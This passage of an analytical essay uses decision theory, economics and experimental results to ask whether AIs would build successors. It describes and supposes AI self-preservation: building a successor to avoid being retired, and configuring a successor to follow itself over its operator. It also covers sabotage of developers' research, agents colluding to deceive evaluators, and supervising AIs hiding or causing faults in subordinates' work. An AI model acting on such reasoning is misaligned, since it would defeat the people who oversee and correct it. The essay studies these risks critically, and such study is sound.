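Salib's AI waits until it has solved alignment, but an AI that is merely hopeful might not wait. Let *u* be the value to AI1 of carrying on as it is, and *U* the value of having a successor that shares its goals. Suppose that a successor with other goals leaves AI1 with 0. If the chance of success is *p*, building the successor is worth *pU* on average. It pays when *pU* > *u*, or

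*p* > *u*/*U*.

The chance of success AI1 should require depends on how much it stands to gain. If *U* is a million times *u*, AI1 should build the successor at any chance better than one in a million. If *U* = 1.25*u*, the chance should be above 80 per cent. In the earlier example from Gans's model, the paperclip AI could get 1 unit by trade or 6 from a loyal subordinate, so a chance of loyalty above one in six would be enough, far below the 100 per cent certainty that Gans asks for in his blog post.

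The threshold falls further if AI1 has little to lose. Suppose AI1 expects its developers to retire it with probability 0.9 unless it acts, and that it achieves nothing once retired. Carrying on is then worth only 0.1*u*. With *U* = 1.25*u*, the threshold drops from 80 per cent to 8 per cent, as long as building the successor removes the threat of retirement. Salib points out that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, which he treats as a reason for AIs to obstruct the development of better ones. It also gives an AI a reason to build its own successor quickly. An AI that only wanted paperclips to exist would care less about being retired, because it might expect its replacement to make them.

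An AI whose goal has diminishing returns will be more careful. If it values the square root of the number of paperclips, a million times as many paperclips are worth only a thousand times as much to it, and the threshold rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. An AI that just wants to keep one factory running well may have almost nothing to gain from a successor. The argument that Gans and Salib both make is therefore least likely to restrain the AI in their main example, which always wants more paperclips.

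Failure might also have a negative value, −*F*, which raises the threshold to (*u* + *F*)/(*U* + *F*). If failure would be as bad as success would be good, AI1 needs a chance of success slightly above one half, even if *U* is a million times *u*. This extra caution requires a goal under which some outcomes are worse than achieving nothing. Most people have such goals, but an AI that values only the number of paperclips doesn't, because it can't do worse than having none.

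The strongest reason to hold back is that AI1 could build the successor later, after more research on alignment. Suppose *U* = 100*u* and the chance of success is now 30 per cent, so building now is worth 30*u*. If research would raise the chance to 60 per cent, and AI1 has an 80 per cent chance of still running when the research is finished, waiting is worth 0.8 × 60*u* = 48*u*, plus whatever AI1 achieves in the meantime. If AI1 has only a 10 per cent chance of still running by then, waiting for the research is worth 6*u* and it should build now. People who doubt their own solution can leave the problem to others who share most of their values, but a paperclip AI can't count on anyone else to build a successor whose goal is to make paperclips.

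The pause Salib predicts is therefore most plausible for AIs that have modest goals or can expect to keep running for a long time.

### Delegating to a misaligned agent

In the cases considered so far, a successor either shares AI1's goals completely or is worthless to it. Most successors would probably fall in between. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a principal should delegate to an agent whose values differ somewhat from its own. They weigh the difference in values against the accuracy of the agent's beliefs and the agent's reach, meaning the range of actions and problems open to it.

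The conditions for trusting an agent with every possible decision are very demanding. Even if the two want the same things, the principal must be willing to defer to the agent's expectations. If she learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least 10, she must also expect it to be worth at least 10. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that if the two may want different things, the agent must rank actions as the principal would after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

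A narrower task requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and believes that her adviser always puts the chance at 60 per cent when it is going to rain and 40 per cent when it isn't. Her only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. She should let the adviser decide whatever the ticket's price, even though she won't always agree with him. If the ticket cost 90 cents and he put the chance of rain at 60 per cent, he would turn it down, but she would know from his estimate that it was going to rain and that the ticket was worth a dollar.

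Another example varies only reach, meaning which options an agent can act on. Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut and makes 0.67 per box on average. Bob has the same beliefs, values and decision rule, but he can also reach two boxes with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5, so he makes 1.90 per box. (Herrmann and colleagues give Alice a score of −0.11 and Bob −1.57, where lower is better. Their score effectively counts a missed gain twice, so the plain averages are easier to interpret.) Alice should let Bob choose for her even if he keeps 1 from each box, because she would still get 0.90 per box, more than the 0.67 she makes alone.

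AI1 could reason in the same way. Suppose AI1 cares about how much metal is bent, whoever bends it, and AI2 would control a hundred times as much metal as AI1 does. Even if AI2 cast 90 per cent of its metal, it would still bend ten times as much as AI1 does now. But Bob's extra boxes are harmless to Alice, whereas a more powerful successor can also reach its creator's resources. If it wanted only casting, it would take them and bend nothing. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can make things much worse for the principal.

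AI1 can give a sub-agent only the decisions the sub-agent is suited to make, and keep the rest. A successor makes all the decisions, including those where the differences between its values and AI1's do the most harm. AI1 doesn't need to approve of every decision, but it has to judge them as a whole in advance.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent both have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected value. They acknowledge that this is rarely true of AI systems based on neural networks. Their results concern what an AI would have reason to do, and existing models may behave quite differently.

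### Traits that pass through training data

An AI can help create its successor without being a brilliant computer scientist. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib points out that developers may run short of training text and that existing models can write more. The new model then learns partly from the old one's output and may learn more than anyone intended.

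A model can even pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an unusual fondness for owls, generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers call this subliminal learning. According to their blog post, *Subliminal Learning*, misalignment can spread in the same way, but only if the teacher and student share a base model.

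This weakens Salib's claim that AI1 would have to interpret its own goals before it could pass them on. The teacher model passed on its preference for owls without having to locate that preference in its parameters. But an AI could hardly rely on this to align a successor. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the mechanism is unclear, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested simple traits such as favourite animals and trees. A goal that guides long-term plans may not transfer as easily.

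The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in small open models. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that traits spread best at intermediate ranks and that training the whole model did not spread them at all.

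The transferred preference also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, always opening with Qwen's standard introductory text. Before this training, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training at one intermediate rank, it named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same introduction, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. A successor that had its creator's goal only after one particular introduction would be of little use to its creator.

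These results may not carry over to larger commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's own service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The finding may matter more to the human at the top of the chain than to AI1. Someone who checked the teacher's output would see only numbers, so an unwanted trait could reach the next generation unnoticed, without either AI trying to pass it on.

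### What models choose when they configure a successor

Models already help with much of the work of building their successors, including generating training data, evaluating partly trained versions and steering training runs (Hao and Ho, 2026, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*). That study is itself alignment research done with a lot of AI help. Claude models paraphrased the questions for the training data, wrote the answers and helped design the tests, while the researchers chose the hypotheses and interpreted the results.

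Such work is weak evidence about whether an AI would choose to build a successor, because a model that writes training data on request has not weighed the chance that the new model will have goals different from its own. Salib predicts a plateau when AIs have a say, so continued progress under human direction doesn't refute his prediction. That progress also makes the prediction hard to test, though a model that resisted the work because it distrusted the new model would be evidence for it.

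Even under human direction, a model has some discretion, for example when it grades other models' output. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, says Anthropic tested whether Claude models gave transcripts higher grades when told that Claude had written them. Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, measurably favoured those transcripts. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. These figures are second-hand. A larger bias of this kind could tilt a successor's training towards the grader's own habits, even if the grader didn't intend it.

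Hao and Ho tested how models would configure a successor. They trained five open models to give particular answers about what "I" refers to: the model's weights (its parameters), the running process, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The training dialogues stated what the model was and what would count as its end, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios and averaged the results over the five models.

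The answers bear on Salib's case of exact copies. Models trained to identify with their running process agreed 11 per cent of the time when a maintainer proposed to shut them down and give their work to an identical copy. Those trained to identify with their goal agreed 95 per cent of the time, and untrained models 47 per cent. So whether a model objects to being replaced by a copy depends heavily on what it identifies with, and a short course of training can change that.

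In another scenario, the model has developed a much more capable successor and will be retired once the successor is in use, though a backup will remain. The model can train the successor to be a continuation of itself, to put instructions from the model and its backup first, or to follow the operator, the human in charge.

| What "I" refers to | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first | Successor follows the operator |
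|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Without special training, the models almost always handed control of the successor to the operator. After training only on statements about what they were, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time. This is a bad sign for stable delegation, because the operator usually lost authority over the next generation even though no one had trained these models to want power or survival.

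The models also influenced what their successors would take themselves to be. Hao and Ho gave them a set of training examples divided equally among six answers to the question of what "I" refers to, and let them raise one answer's share to half. The trained models raised the share of their own answer 67 to 88 per cent of the time. Untrained models, which had no answer of their own, still raised some answer's share 67 per cent of the time. The training therefore affected which answer the models promoted more than how often they interfered.

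The models' answers depended heavily on the options they were given. In a further scenario, the model was the last holder of whatever it identified with, and could either keep this in its successor or replace it. When Hao and Ho asked untrained models about their preferences, the models chose to keep it 98 per cent of the time. The same models chose the operator 96 per cent of the time when the operator was an option. They seem to favour continuity when the question contains no reason against it, and to defer to people when they are given that choice.

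All of these are answers to hypothetical questions, and no model had access to tools or to its own weights. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, with a small set of dialogues. A test item in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers more blatant disloyalty, giving a model the option of aligning its successor to the model's own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. A model that rejects this on a test might still favour itself in the less obvious ways that Hao and Ho measured.

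Hao and Ho's successor scenarios don't let the model decline to build a successor, and the options don't state how likely the successor is to turn against its creator. The models could therefore prefer a successor like themselves without having to consider whether they could produce one. To test Salib's argument, researchers would have to offer a model a stronger successor with, say, a 30 per cent chance of having different goals, and let the model decline. They could then vary the odds, the possible gain and the threat of retirement to see whether the model's choices followed the break-even calculation.

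## Choices over several generations and between rival creators

A creator that trusts its creation may still have to worry about what the creation will build. Suppose AI1 can make an AI2 whose goals are close enough to its own for AI2 to be useful. If AI2 then makes an AI3, AI1 faces an agent that it didn't choose and probably can't stop. This problem doesn't arise for Gans's paperclip AI, because the first AI it could build would already take everything.

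### An illustration with alternating choices

The payoffs in this example are only illustrative. Each generation can create one agent or none. Its payoff is 1 if it creates nothing, 3 if it creates an agent that creates nothing, and 0 if it creates an agent that creates another. The last possible generation cannot create an agent, perhaps because no available hardware could run anything more capable.

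With four possible generations, backward induction starts from the fourth. The fourth can't create a successor, so the third can safely create it and get 3 instead of 1. If the second created the third, the third would therefore create the fourth, and the second would end up with 0. The second can foresee this, so it creates nothing and gets 1. That makes it safe for the first generation to create the second.

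With one generation fewer, the second generation would create the third, so the first creates nothing. Each extra possible generation reverses the first agent's choice, so it creates if the number of possible generations is even and abstains if it is odd. No chain goes beyond a single creation, yet the first choice depends on agents that will never exist. The pattern also depends on a creator getting 0 when its creation goes on to create. If the creator still got 2, every generation that could create would do so.

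An AI would probably not know whether the number of generations still possible was odd or even. Suppose instead that there is no last generation. Then it can't be an equilibrium for every generation to create an agent, or for none to. If every generation did, each would get 0 and could get 1 by creating nothing. If none did, any generation could get 3 by creating an agent that created nothing itself.

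Alternating patterns are equilibria. If odd generations create and even ones don't, each odd generation gets 3 and would get only 1 by abstaining, while each even generation gets 1 and would get 0 by creating. The reverse pattern is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs favour neither. The first generation can't agree on a pattern with the next one, which doesn't exist yet.

In another equilibrium, every generation creates with probability 2/3. Creating then yields 3 if the creation abstains, which happens one time in three, and nothing otherwise. This averages 1, the same as abstaining, so each generation expects what it would have had if creation were impossible. This is the break-even calculation for successors, except that the risk now comes from the creation's next choice. Such a chain adds two agents on average before it stops, and about 13 per cent of the time it adds five or more.

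Uncertainty about where the limit lies can make matters worse. Suppose each new agent has an even chance of being unable to create. If every agent that can create does so, a creator gets 3 when its creation is unable to create and 0 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. It is now an equilibrium for all of them to create, because each one's creation may be the last. The same holds whenever the chance that a new agent is unable to create is above one in three.

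The difficulty disappears if a creator can bind the agent it creates not to create others. The creator then gets 3 no matter how many generations are possible, so every generation that is free to choose gains by creating one bound agent. Even if an agent that escaped the binding would certainly create, the creator would still do better than by abstaining as long as the binding failed less than two times in three. A human at the top of the chain would presumably insist on a much lower failure rate.

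### Self-stable institutions

Economists have studied a similar problem in politics, where those in power choose the rules under which others will make the next choice. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin begin *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012) with an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, in which the middle class would feel secure enough to invest. But the middle class could then bring in democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

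These are the payoffs of 1, 3 and 0 from the illustration, with three possible generations. In this theory, a state is stable if the people able to change it don't prefer any other stable state they could reach. An arrangement can therefore last because the better alternatives are unstable. If the middle class feared that democracy would lead to something worse for itself, it would stop at constitutional monarchy, so the elite could safely concede one.

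The elite must also care enough about the distant future, since an impatient elite might accept a constitution for the sake of a few good years. The same goes for AIs. Suppose the payoffs in the illustration arrive every year, and a created AI waits a while before creating another. Its creator then gains if the wait covers more than a third of the years the creator cares about.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive if a society used them to vote on whether to replace them. A rule here is the number of votes needed to change the status quo. It is self-stable if no alternative rule has enough supporters to replace it under that number. Voters who expect to oppose changes more often than other voters do will want a higher number.

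One of their examples is a society of five voters in which no rule is self-stable. Three voters would most like a change to require 2 votes, one would prefer 3 and one 4. All five want to raise the number from 1 and lower it from 5. If it is 4, four voters will lower it to 3, and if it is 3, three voters will lower it to 2. But the other two voters can then raise it back to 3, because two votes are now enough.

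Barbera and Jackson's definition compares each rule only with its immediate replacement. If the voters looked further ahead, the rule of 3 could last, because the three who want to lower it would see that the other two would then raise it again. As in the alternating pattern, a choice is safe when its replacement would be overturned.

Their remedy is a separate rule for amendments. They prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it takes a unanimous vote. In the society of five, the voter who likes 3 best would veto any change. A weak amendment rule makes the ordinary rule less stable. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55 per cent.

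A chain of AIs has the same weak point. "Do not touch the customer records" is an ordinary rule, while the amendment rule determines who may change it for the next agent. If AI1 may rewrite the limit whenever it writes AI2's instructions, the limit applies to AI2 only if AI1 leaves it in. The amendment rule needs its own rule about who may change it, which needs another in turn, and so on. Barbera and Jackson mention this regress in a footnote and end it by letting one rule govern all the higher levels.

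### Races between creators

If a rival may well build a powerful AI anyway, a creator gains less by holding back. Suppose this lowers the value of creating nothing in the illustration from 1 to 0.3. In the equilibrium where all generations create with the same probability, that probability then rises from 2/3 to 9/10, and the average number of agents added rises from two to nine.

Two rivals who choose at the same time may be in either of two well-known games. These are illustrative payoffs to one of two AIs that can each create a stronger AI or hold back.

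| Game | This AI's choice | Rival holds back | Rival creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Create | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Create | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, creating is better whatever the rival does, so both create and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. In the stag hunt, each AI does best by matching its rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to hold back or for both to create. With these figures, an AI should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

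Salib suggests in a footnote that AI development may be a stag hunt, in which everyone builds AI to defend against everyone else's or nobody builds it. Whether it is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on the control problem. Suppose an AI that creates another while its rivals hold back gets 5 if its creation is loyal and 0 otherwise. If loyalty is 80 per cent likely, creating alone is worth 4, which is more than joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 per cent, creating alone is worth 2, which is less than joint restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. So if alignment is as hard as Salib thinks, joint restraint can be an equilibrium. But a race is also an equilibrium as long as an AI that holds back alone gets nothing and creating offers any chance of a positive payoff.

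Salib thinks AIs could reach the better outcome more easily than people can. Several dozen laboratories around the world could make breakthroughs in machine learning, and they have different incentives and often can't communicate. By contrast, the first AI able to improve itself would have no rivals of its own kind, and perhaps only a few would soon follow. These AIs might also show one another their code, or one might infer what a rival will do because the rival is its exact copy.

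Salib acknowledges that people would still be building AIs. He imagines that the AIs might stop this too, by corrupting research data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or producing results that lead nowhere. That might well slow AI progress, but AIs that secretly sabotaged their developers would already have broken the limits set by the first principal.

### Reading a rival's code

Program games formalize the idea that AIs could cooperate by showing each other their code. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

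The simplest cooperative program holds back if the other program is identical to it and creates otherwise. If both AIs submit it in the prisoner's dilemma above, both get 3. If one AI switched to any other program, its rival would create, and it would get at most 1. Readable code therefore makes joint restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If one AI's program always creates, the other AI can do no better than to create too.

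The identical-copy program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that one irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, makes it defect. Rival developers are very unlikely to write identical AIs.

A sturdier program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Another program can't exploit it, because it never cooperates without proof. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other. A short proof that both cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving its own reasoning sound, but here it helps two agents trust each other, because it implies that a system that can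 prove a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself.

Such results are hard to predict without working through the proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) reports designs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and others that defect when one would expect them to cooperate, even when each can see the other's procedures in full. The outcome between DupocBot and its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it.

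Language models can read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code.

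Reading an AI's choice with that accuracy could be enough to deter it from creating agents. Suppose the rival predicts the choice correctly 88 per cent of the time and copies whatever it predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, holding back is then worth 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and creating is worth 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. But in a race whose winner takes nearly everything, creating alone might be worth 100 instead of 5. Creating would then be worth almost 13, and the AI would be deterred only if it were transparent enough for the rival to predict its choice correctly more than 98 per cent of the time.

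Rivals may also write code to mislead. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs against each other over ten rounds of revision, only the models told to use deception included feints. Those models didn't do much better than their opponents, which is mildly encouraging. However, the study cites earlier work in which learning agents that could see each other's policies failed to settle on cooperation.

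A larger problem for Salib is that the code in these experiments is separate from the AI that wrote it. Each model submits a short, readable program that fully determines its move in the game. The model itself consists of billions of parameters, and it could publish a promise in Python and then do something else. Salib concedes in a footnote that the relevant code would have to be comprehensible, which may be a hard problem. His argument about successors depends on that difficulty, because AI1 cannot align AI2 while it can't interpret the goals in its own network. For the same reason, AI1 couldn't check a rival's goals. If AIs did learn to interpret networks, they could verify each other's restraint, but they would also be much closer to solving alignment and so would have less reason for restraint.

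AIs might still cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, such as that it belongs to the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation in a simple model of evolution, where strategies that score well become more common. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI agents and the company Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

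That is some evidence that AIs can cooperate without exchanging proofs, even when doing so disadvantages them, though those agents were cooperating to trick an evaluator. Duclaux and colleagues consider such cooperation dangerous because many safety methods rely on AIs to check one another. Knowledge that helped AIs agree not to build successors could also help them agree not to report each other.

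### Choosing an aggressive agent on purpose

Rivalry can also affect what kind of agent a creator wants. Usually a principal wants an agent that shares its goals, but if others can see whom it has appointed, it may do better with one that doesn't. The economist John Vickers made this point about companies in his 1985 article *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. Suppose a monopolist faces a possible competitor. Once the competitor has entered, a price war would cost the monopolist more than sharing the market, so a threat to start one isn't credible. But if the monopolist has handed control to a manager who likes to fight, the competitor stays out. Vickers quotes Thomas Schelling, who had earlier made a similar point about using sadists to guard prisoners.

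When both sides do this, they can both lose. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The owners care only about profit but may pay their managers partly for sales. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce.

Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is total output, each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 15. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 5 units and earns 5 on each, for a profit of 25. A manager paid partly for sales revenue counts only part of the cost. If c is 10, for example, a contract that weights profit at 70 per cent and revenue at 30 per cent makes the manager act as if each unit cost 7.

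If only one owner offers this contract, that firm makes 7 units and its rival cuts back to 4. The price is then 4 above cost, so the aggressive firm earns 28 and the other earns 16. If both owners offer it, each firm makes 6 units, the price is only 3 above cost, and each firm earns 18. Neither owner gains by withdrawing the contract, because a firm whose manager maximises profit earns only 16 against an aggressive rival. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would earn 25 if neither offered the contract but earns 18 when both do. Customers benefit from the lower price, but bystanders might not benefit from a race between AIs.

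An AI with rivals could have the same reason to create an AI without a limit that it keeps itself. Suppose AI1 never bids for more computing power than it needs. It might still want AI2 to be known for bidding without restraint, since rivals might then give way. AI1 would then deliberately leave the limit out of AI2, even if it could pass it on.

However, this incentive exists only if the managers know each other's contracts and the rival responds to aggression by backing down. Fershtman and Judd show that the result reverses when firms with somewhat different products compete on price. In that case, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same, so both owners choose less aggressive managers and earn more. The distortion fades away when the number of firms is very large, and a monopolist has no reason for it.

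In these models, transparency therefore lets programs make their restraint conditional on a rival's restraint, but it also lets owners profit from an aggressive manager. The effects differ because of what the contract may depend on. Suppose each owner could tell the manager to maximise profit if the rival's manager had the same instructions, and otherwise to act as if costs were 3 lower. Both firms would earn 25, and an owner who chose a more aggressive manager would get at most 18. Fershtman and Judd exclude contracts that depend on the other firm's results, partly because such contracts might be illegal aids to collusion.

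According to Fanti, Gori and Sodini in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, if owners have to bargain with managers over their contracts, the sales incentives may never appear, and the prisoner's dilemma goes away. AI creators can't count on this, because an agent that doesn't exist yet can't bargain over what it will be.

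## Incentives when a subordinate has two principals

When a human instructs AI1 and AI1 creates AI2, the human bears the consequences but usually watches neither of them work. AI1 writes AI2's instructions, checks its output and reports to the human, who therefore depends on AI1 both to manage AI2 and to report honestly on its work. But reporting a fault in that work may make AI1 look like a poor manager.

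### When the supervisor sides with the worker

The economist Jean Tirole analysed a chain of principal, supervisor and agent in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Only the agent produces anything, and the supervisor's job is to find out what the principal can't see. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal can base payments on delivery but not on quality. An engineer inspects a sample and reports how many pieces are faulty, but he can always understate the number.

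If the principal can observe every payment, she can give the engineer a fixed salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports faults. She is then as well informed as if she had inspected the sample herself.

Now suppose she contracts only with the engineer, who later hires the worker on terms she doesn't control. She can pay the engineer less when he reports faults and hope that he passes the penalty on to the worker. But the two men do better if the engineer always reports as few faults as possible and they share the full payment. His reports are then worthless however much she pays for them, so she has no reason to hire him.

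In a chain of AIs, the human usually instructs AI1 before AI1 sets AI2's terms. Tirole's result gives the human a reason to fix some of those terms in advance, or at least to read what the two AIs send each other. He notes that American procurement rules already restrict what defence contractors may agree with their subcontractors, though possibly for other reasons.

The reports are completely worthless in this example only because the principal observes nothing but delivery. If she also sees some result that depends on quality, she can link the supervisor's pay to it, which gives him a reason to push the worker. At the extreme, a supervisor who doesn't mind risk could guarantee the principal a fixed sum and keep whatever is left, so he would gain nothing by covering for the worker. AI1 could hardly offer such a guarantee, because it owns nothing it could use to compensate the human for losses.

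Collusion of this kind rarely involves money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees, which made it very hard to learn from them what went on in their shops. Long relationships give people more chances to return favours, and Tirole thinks this may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials around.

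### The price of an honest report

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes the 1986 version of the model, in which the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The principal can then get honest reports by paying a bounty for evidence.

Suppose AI2 would give up 10 to have a fault suppressed, perhaps because it faces a penalty of that size. Favours lose value in transfer, and only 60 per cent of what AI2 gives up reaches AI1. AI2 can therefore offer AI1 at most 6, and the human must offer AI1 more than 6 to report the fault. Tirole's 1992 model assumed such losses, while *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains them partly by the colluding parties' risk aversion.

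The human could also reduce the penalty. At a penalty of 5, a bounty just above 3 would be enough, but AI2 would have less reason to avoid faults. Suppose that taking care reduces AI2's payoff by 2 and lowers the chance of a fault from 50 to 20 per cent. If AI1 reports every fault, AI2 takes care only when the penalty is above 2/0.3, or about 6.7. The human can therefore lower the bounty only to about 4 before AI2 stops taking care. In Tirole's model, the principal likewise combines a reward for the supervisor with weaker incentives for the agent, and gets less effort from the agent than it would with an honest supervisor.

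AI1 might also agree not to check at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. With a penalty of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a fault, AI2 loses 2 on average from an honest check, so it can offer AI1 up to 1.2 to skip it. If checking costs AI1 0.1, the bounty *B* must satisfy 0.2*B* − 0.1 > 1.2, so *B* must exceed 6.5. If only 2 per cent of jobs have faults, *B* must exceed 11. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This fits the example, where the required bounty rises steeply only when checks rarely find a fault.

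The bounty also has an upper limit. Above 10/0.6, or about 16.7, AI1 could ask AI2 to make a fault on purpose, compensate it for the penalty and still profit. The limit is much lower if AI1 doesn't need AI2's consent. Since AI1 writes the instructions, it can cause faults by writing them carelessly, then collect a bounty for each fault. A bounty therefore suits a checker that had no part in the work better than a manager. The human could assign managing and checking to separate AIs, much as companies hire external auditors to check internal ones who may be colluding with the staff.

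Tirole expects organisations that fear collusion to rely on impersonal rules and give middle managers little discretion. But *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving these managers more discretion can prevent harmful collusion with workers when managers and workers have different information. So tight rules for AI1 aren't necessarily safer than giving it more discretion.

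### Two principals, one agent

So far, the human has influenced AI2 only through AI1. In some systems, the human and AI1 can both influence AI2 directly, which economists call common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several principals who each offer incentives to the same agent, at the same time and without coordinating.

The arrangement works best when everyone can see what the agent does. In the earlier example, AI2 could make a website faster by altering customer records. If AI1 values the extra speed at 20 and the human values untouched records at 100, the human can offer AI2 slightly more than 20 to leave the records alone, and AI1 won't offer more than the speed is worth to it. AI2 then leaves the records alone, which is efficient because it gives the two principals the largest total benefit. But the human has paid for a limit that AI1 should have kept anyway.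 If AI1 valued the speed at 150, the efficient outcome would be for AI2 to alter the records. An efficient outcome gives AI1's goal the same weight as the human's, whereas stable delegation requires the human's limit to hold however much AI1 would gain by breaking it.

When AI2's effort is hidden, the principals can also undermine each other. Suppose careful work costs AI2 10 and raises the chance of a good result from one in three to two in three, as in the gold mine. AI2 needs a bonus of 30 for a good result to make careful work worthwhile. Each principal gains 40 from a good result, so careful work raises their combined expected gain by 1/3 × 80, or about 27. The expected bonus payment is only 2/3 × 30 = 20, so they would offer the bonus if they acted together.

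Suppose instead that the two principals act separately and each promises AI2 a bonus of 15 for a good result. Each then expects 2/3 × (40 − 15), or about 16.7. But either could cancel the other's bonus by charging AI2 15 for every good result. AI2 would stop taking care, and the principal who made the charge would expect 1/3 × (40 + 15), or about 18.3. With these figures, however the principals split the bonus, one of them gains by cancelling the other's share, so they never get careful work in equilibrium.

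Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals' combined payments are always the lowest that would induce the action the agent takes, so any waste lies in the choice of action. They also prove that separate principals get an efficient action if and only if they could collude to get the ideal action for what they would pay if they could see everything. In the example they can't, because they pay 20 on average for work that costs AI2 10.

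AI1 can cancel the human's incentives for AI2 more easily than the human can cancel AI1's. If the human rewards AI2 for care, AI1 can mark careful work down for being slow, or rerun AI2 until it answers quickly. The human may see only AI1's report, which would make it hard to counter AI1's incentives in the same way.

### Who monitors the monitor

If AI1 needs a supervisor, that supervisor may need another, and so on. Leonid Hurwicz discussed this old problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, as did David Rahman in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The chain can end with a supervisor that has enough reason of its own to check.

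Suppose AI1 gains 6 by hiding a fault and receives no bounty, but the human sometimes rechecks jobs that AI1 has passed, and AI1 loses 120 if a recheck finds a hidden fault. AI1 then gains by hiding faults only if the human rechecks fewer than 5 per cent of these jobs. A recheck costs the human 1 and saves 100 when it finds a fault, so rechecking is worthwhile only if more than 1 per cent of passed jobs contain one. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the human rechecks 5 per cent of passed jobs at random, and 1 per cent of passed jobs contain a hidden fault. Nobody has to supervise the human, because the human bears the loss from any fault that gets through.

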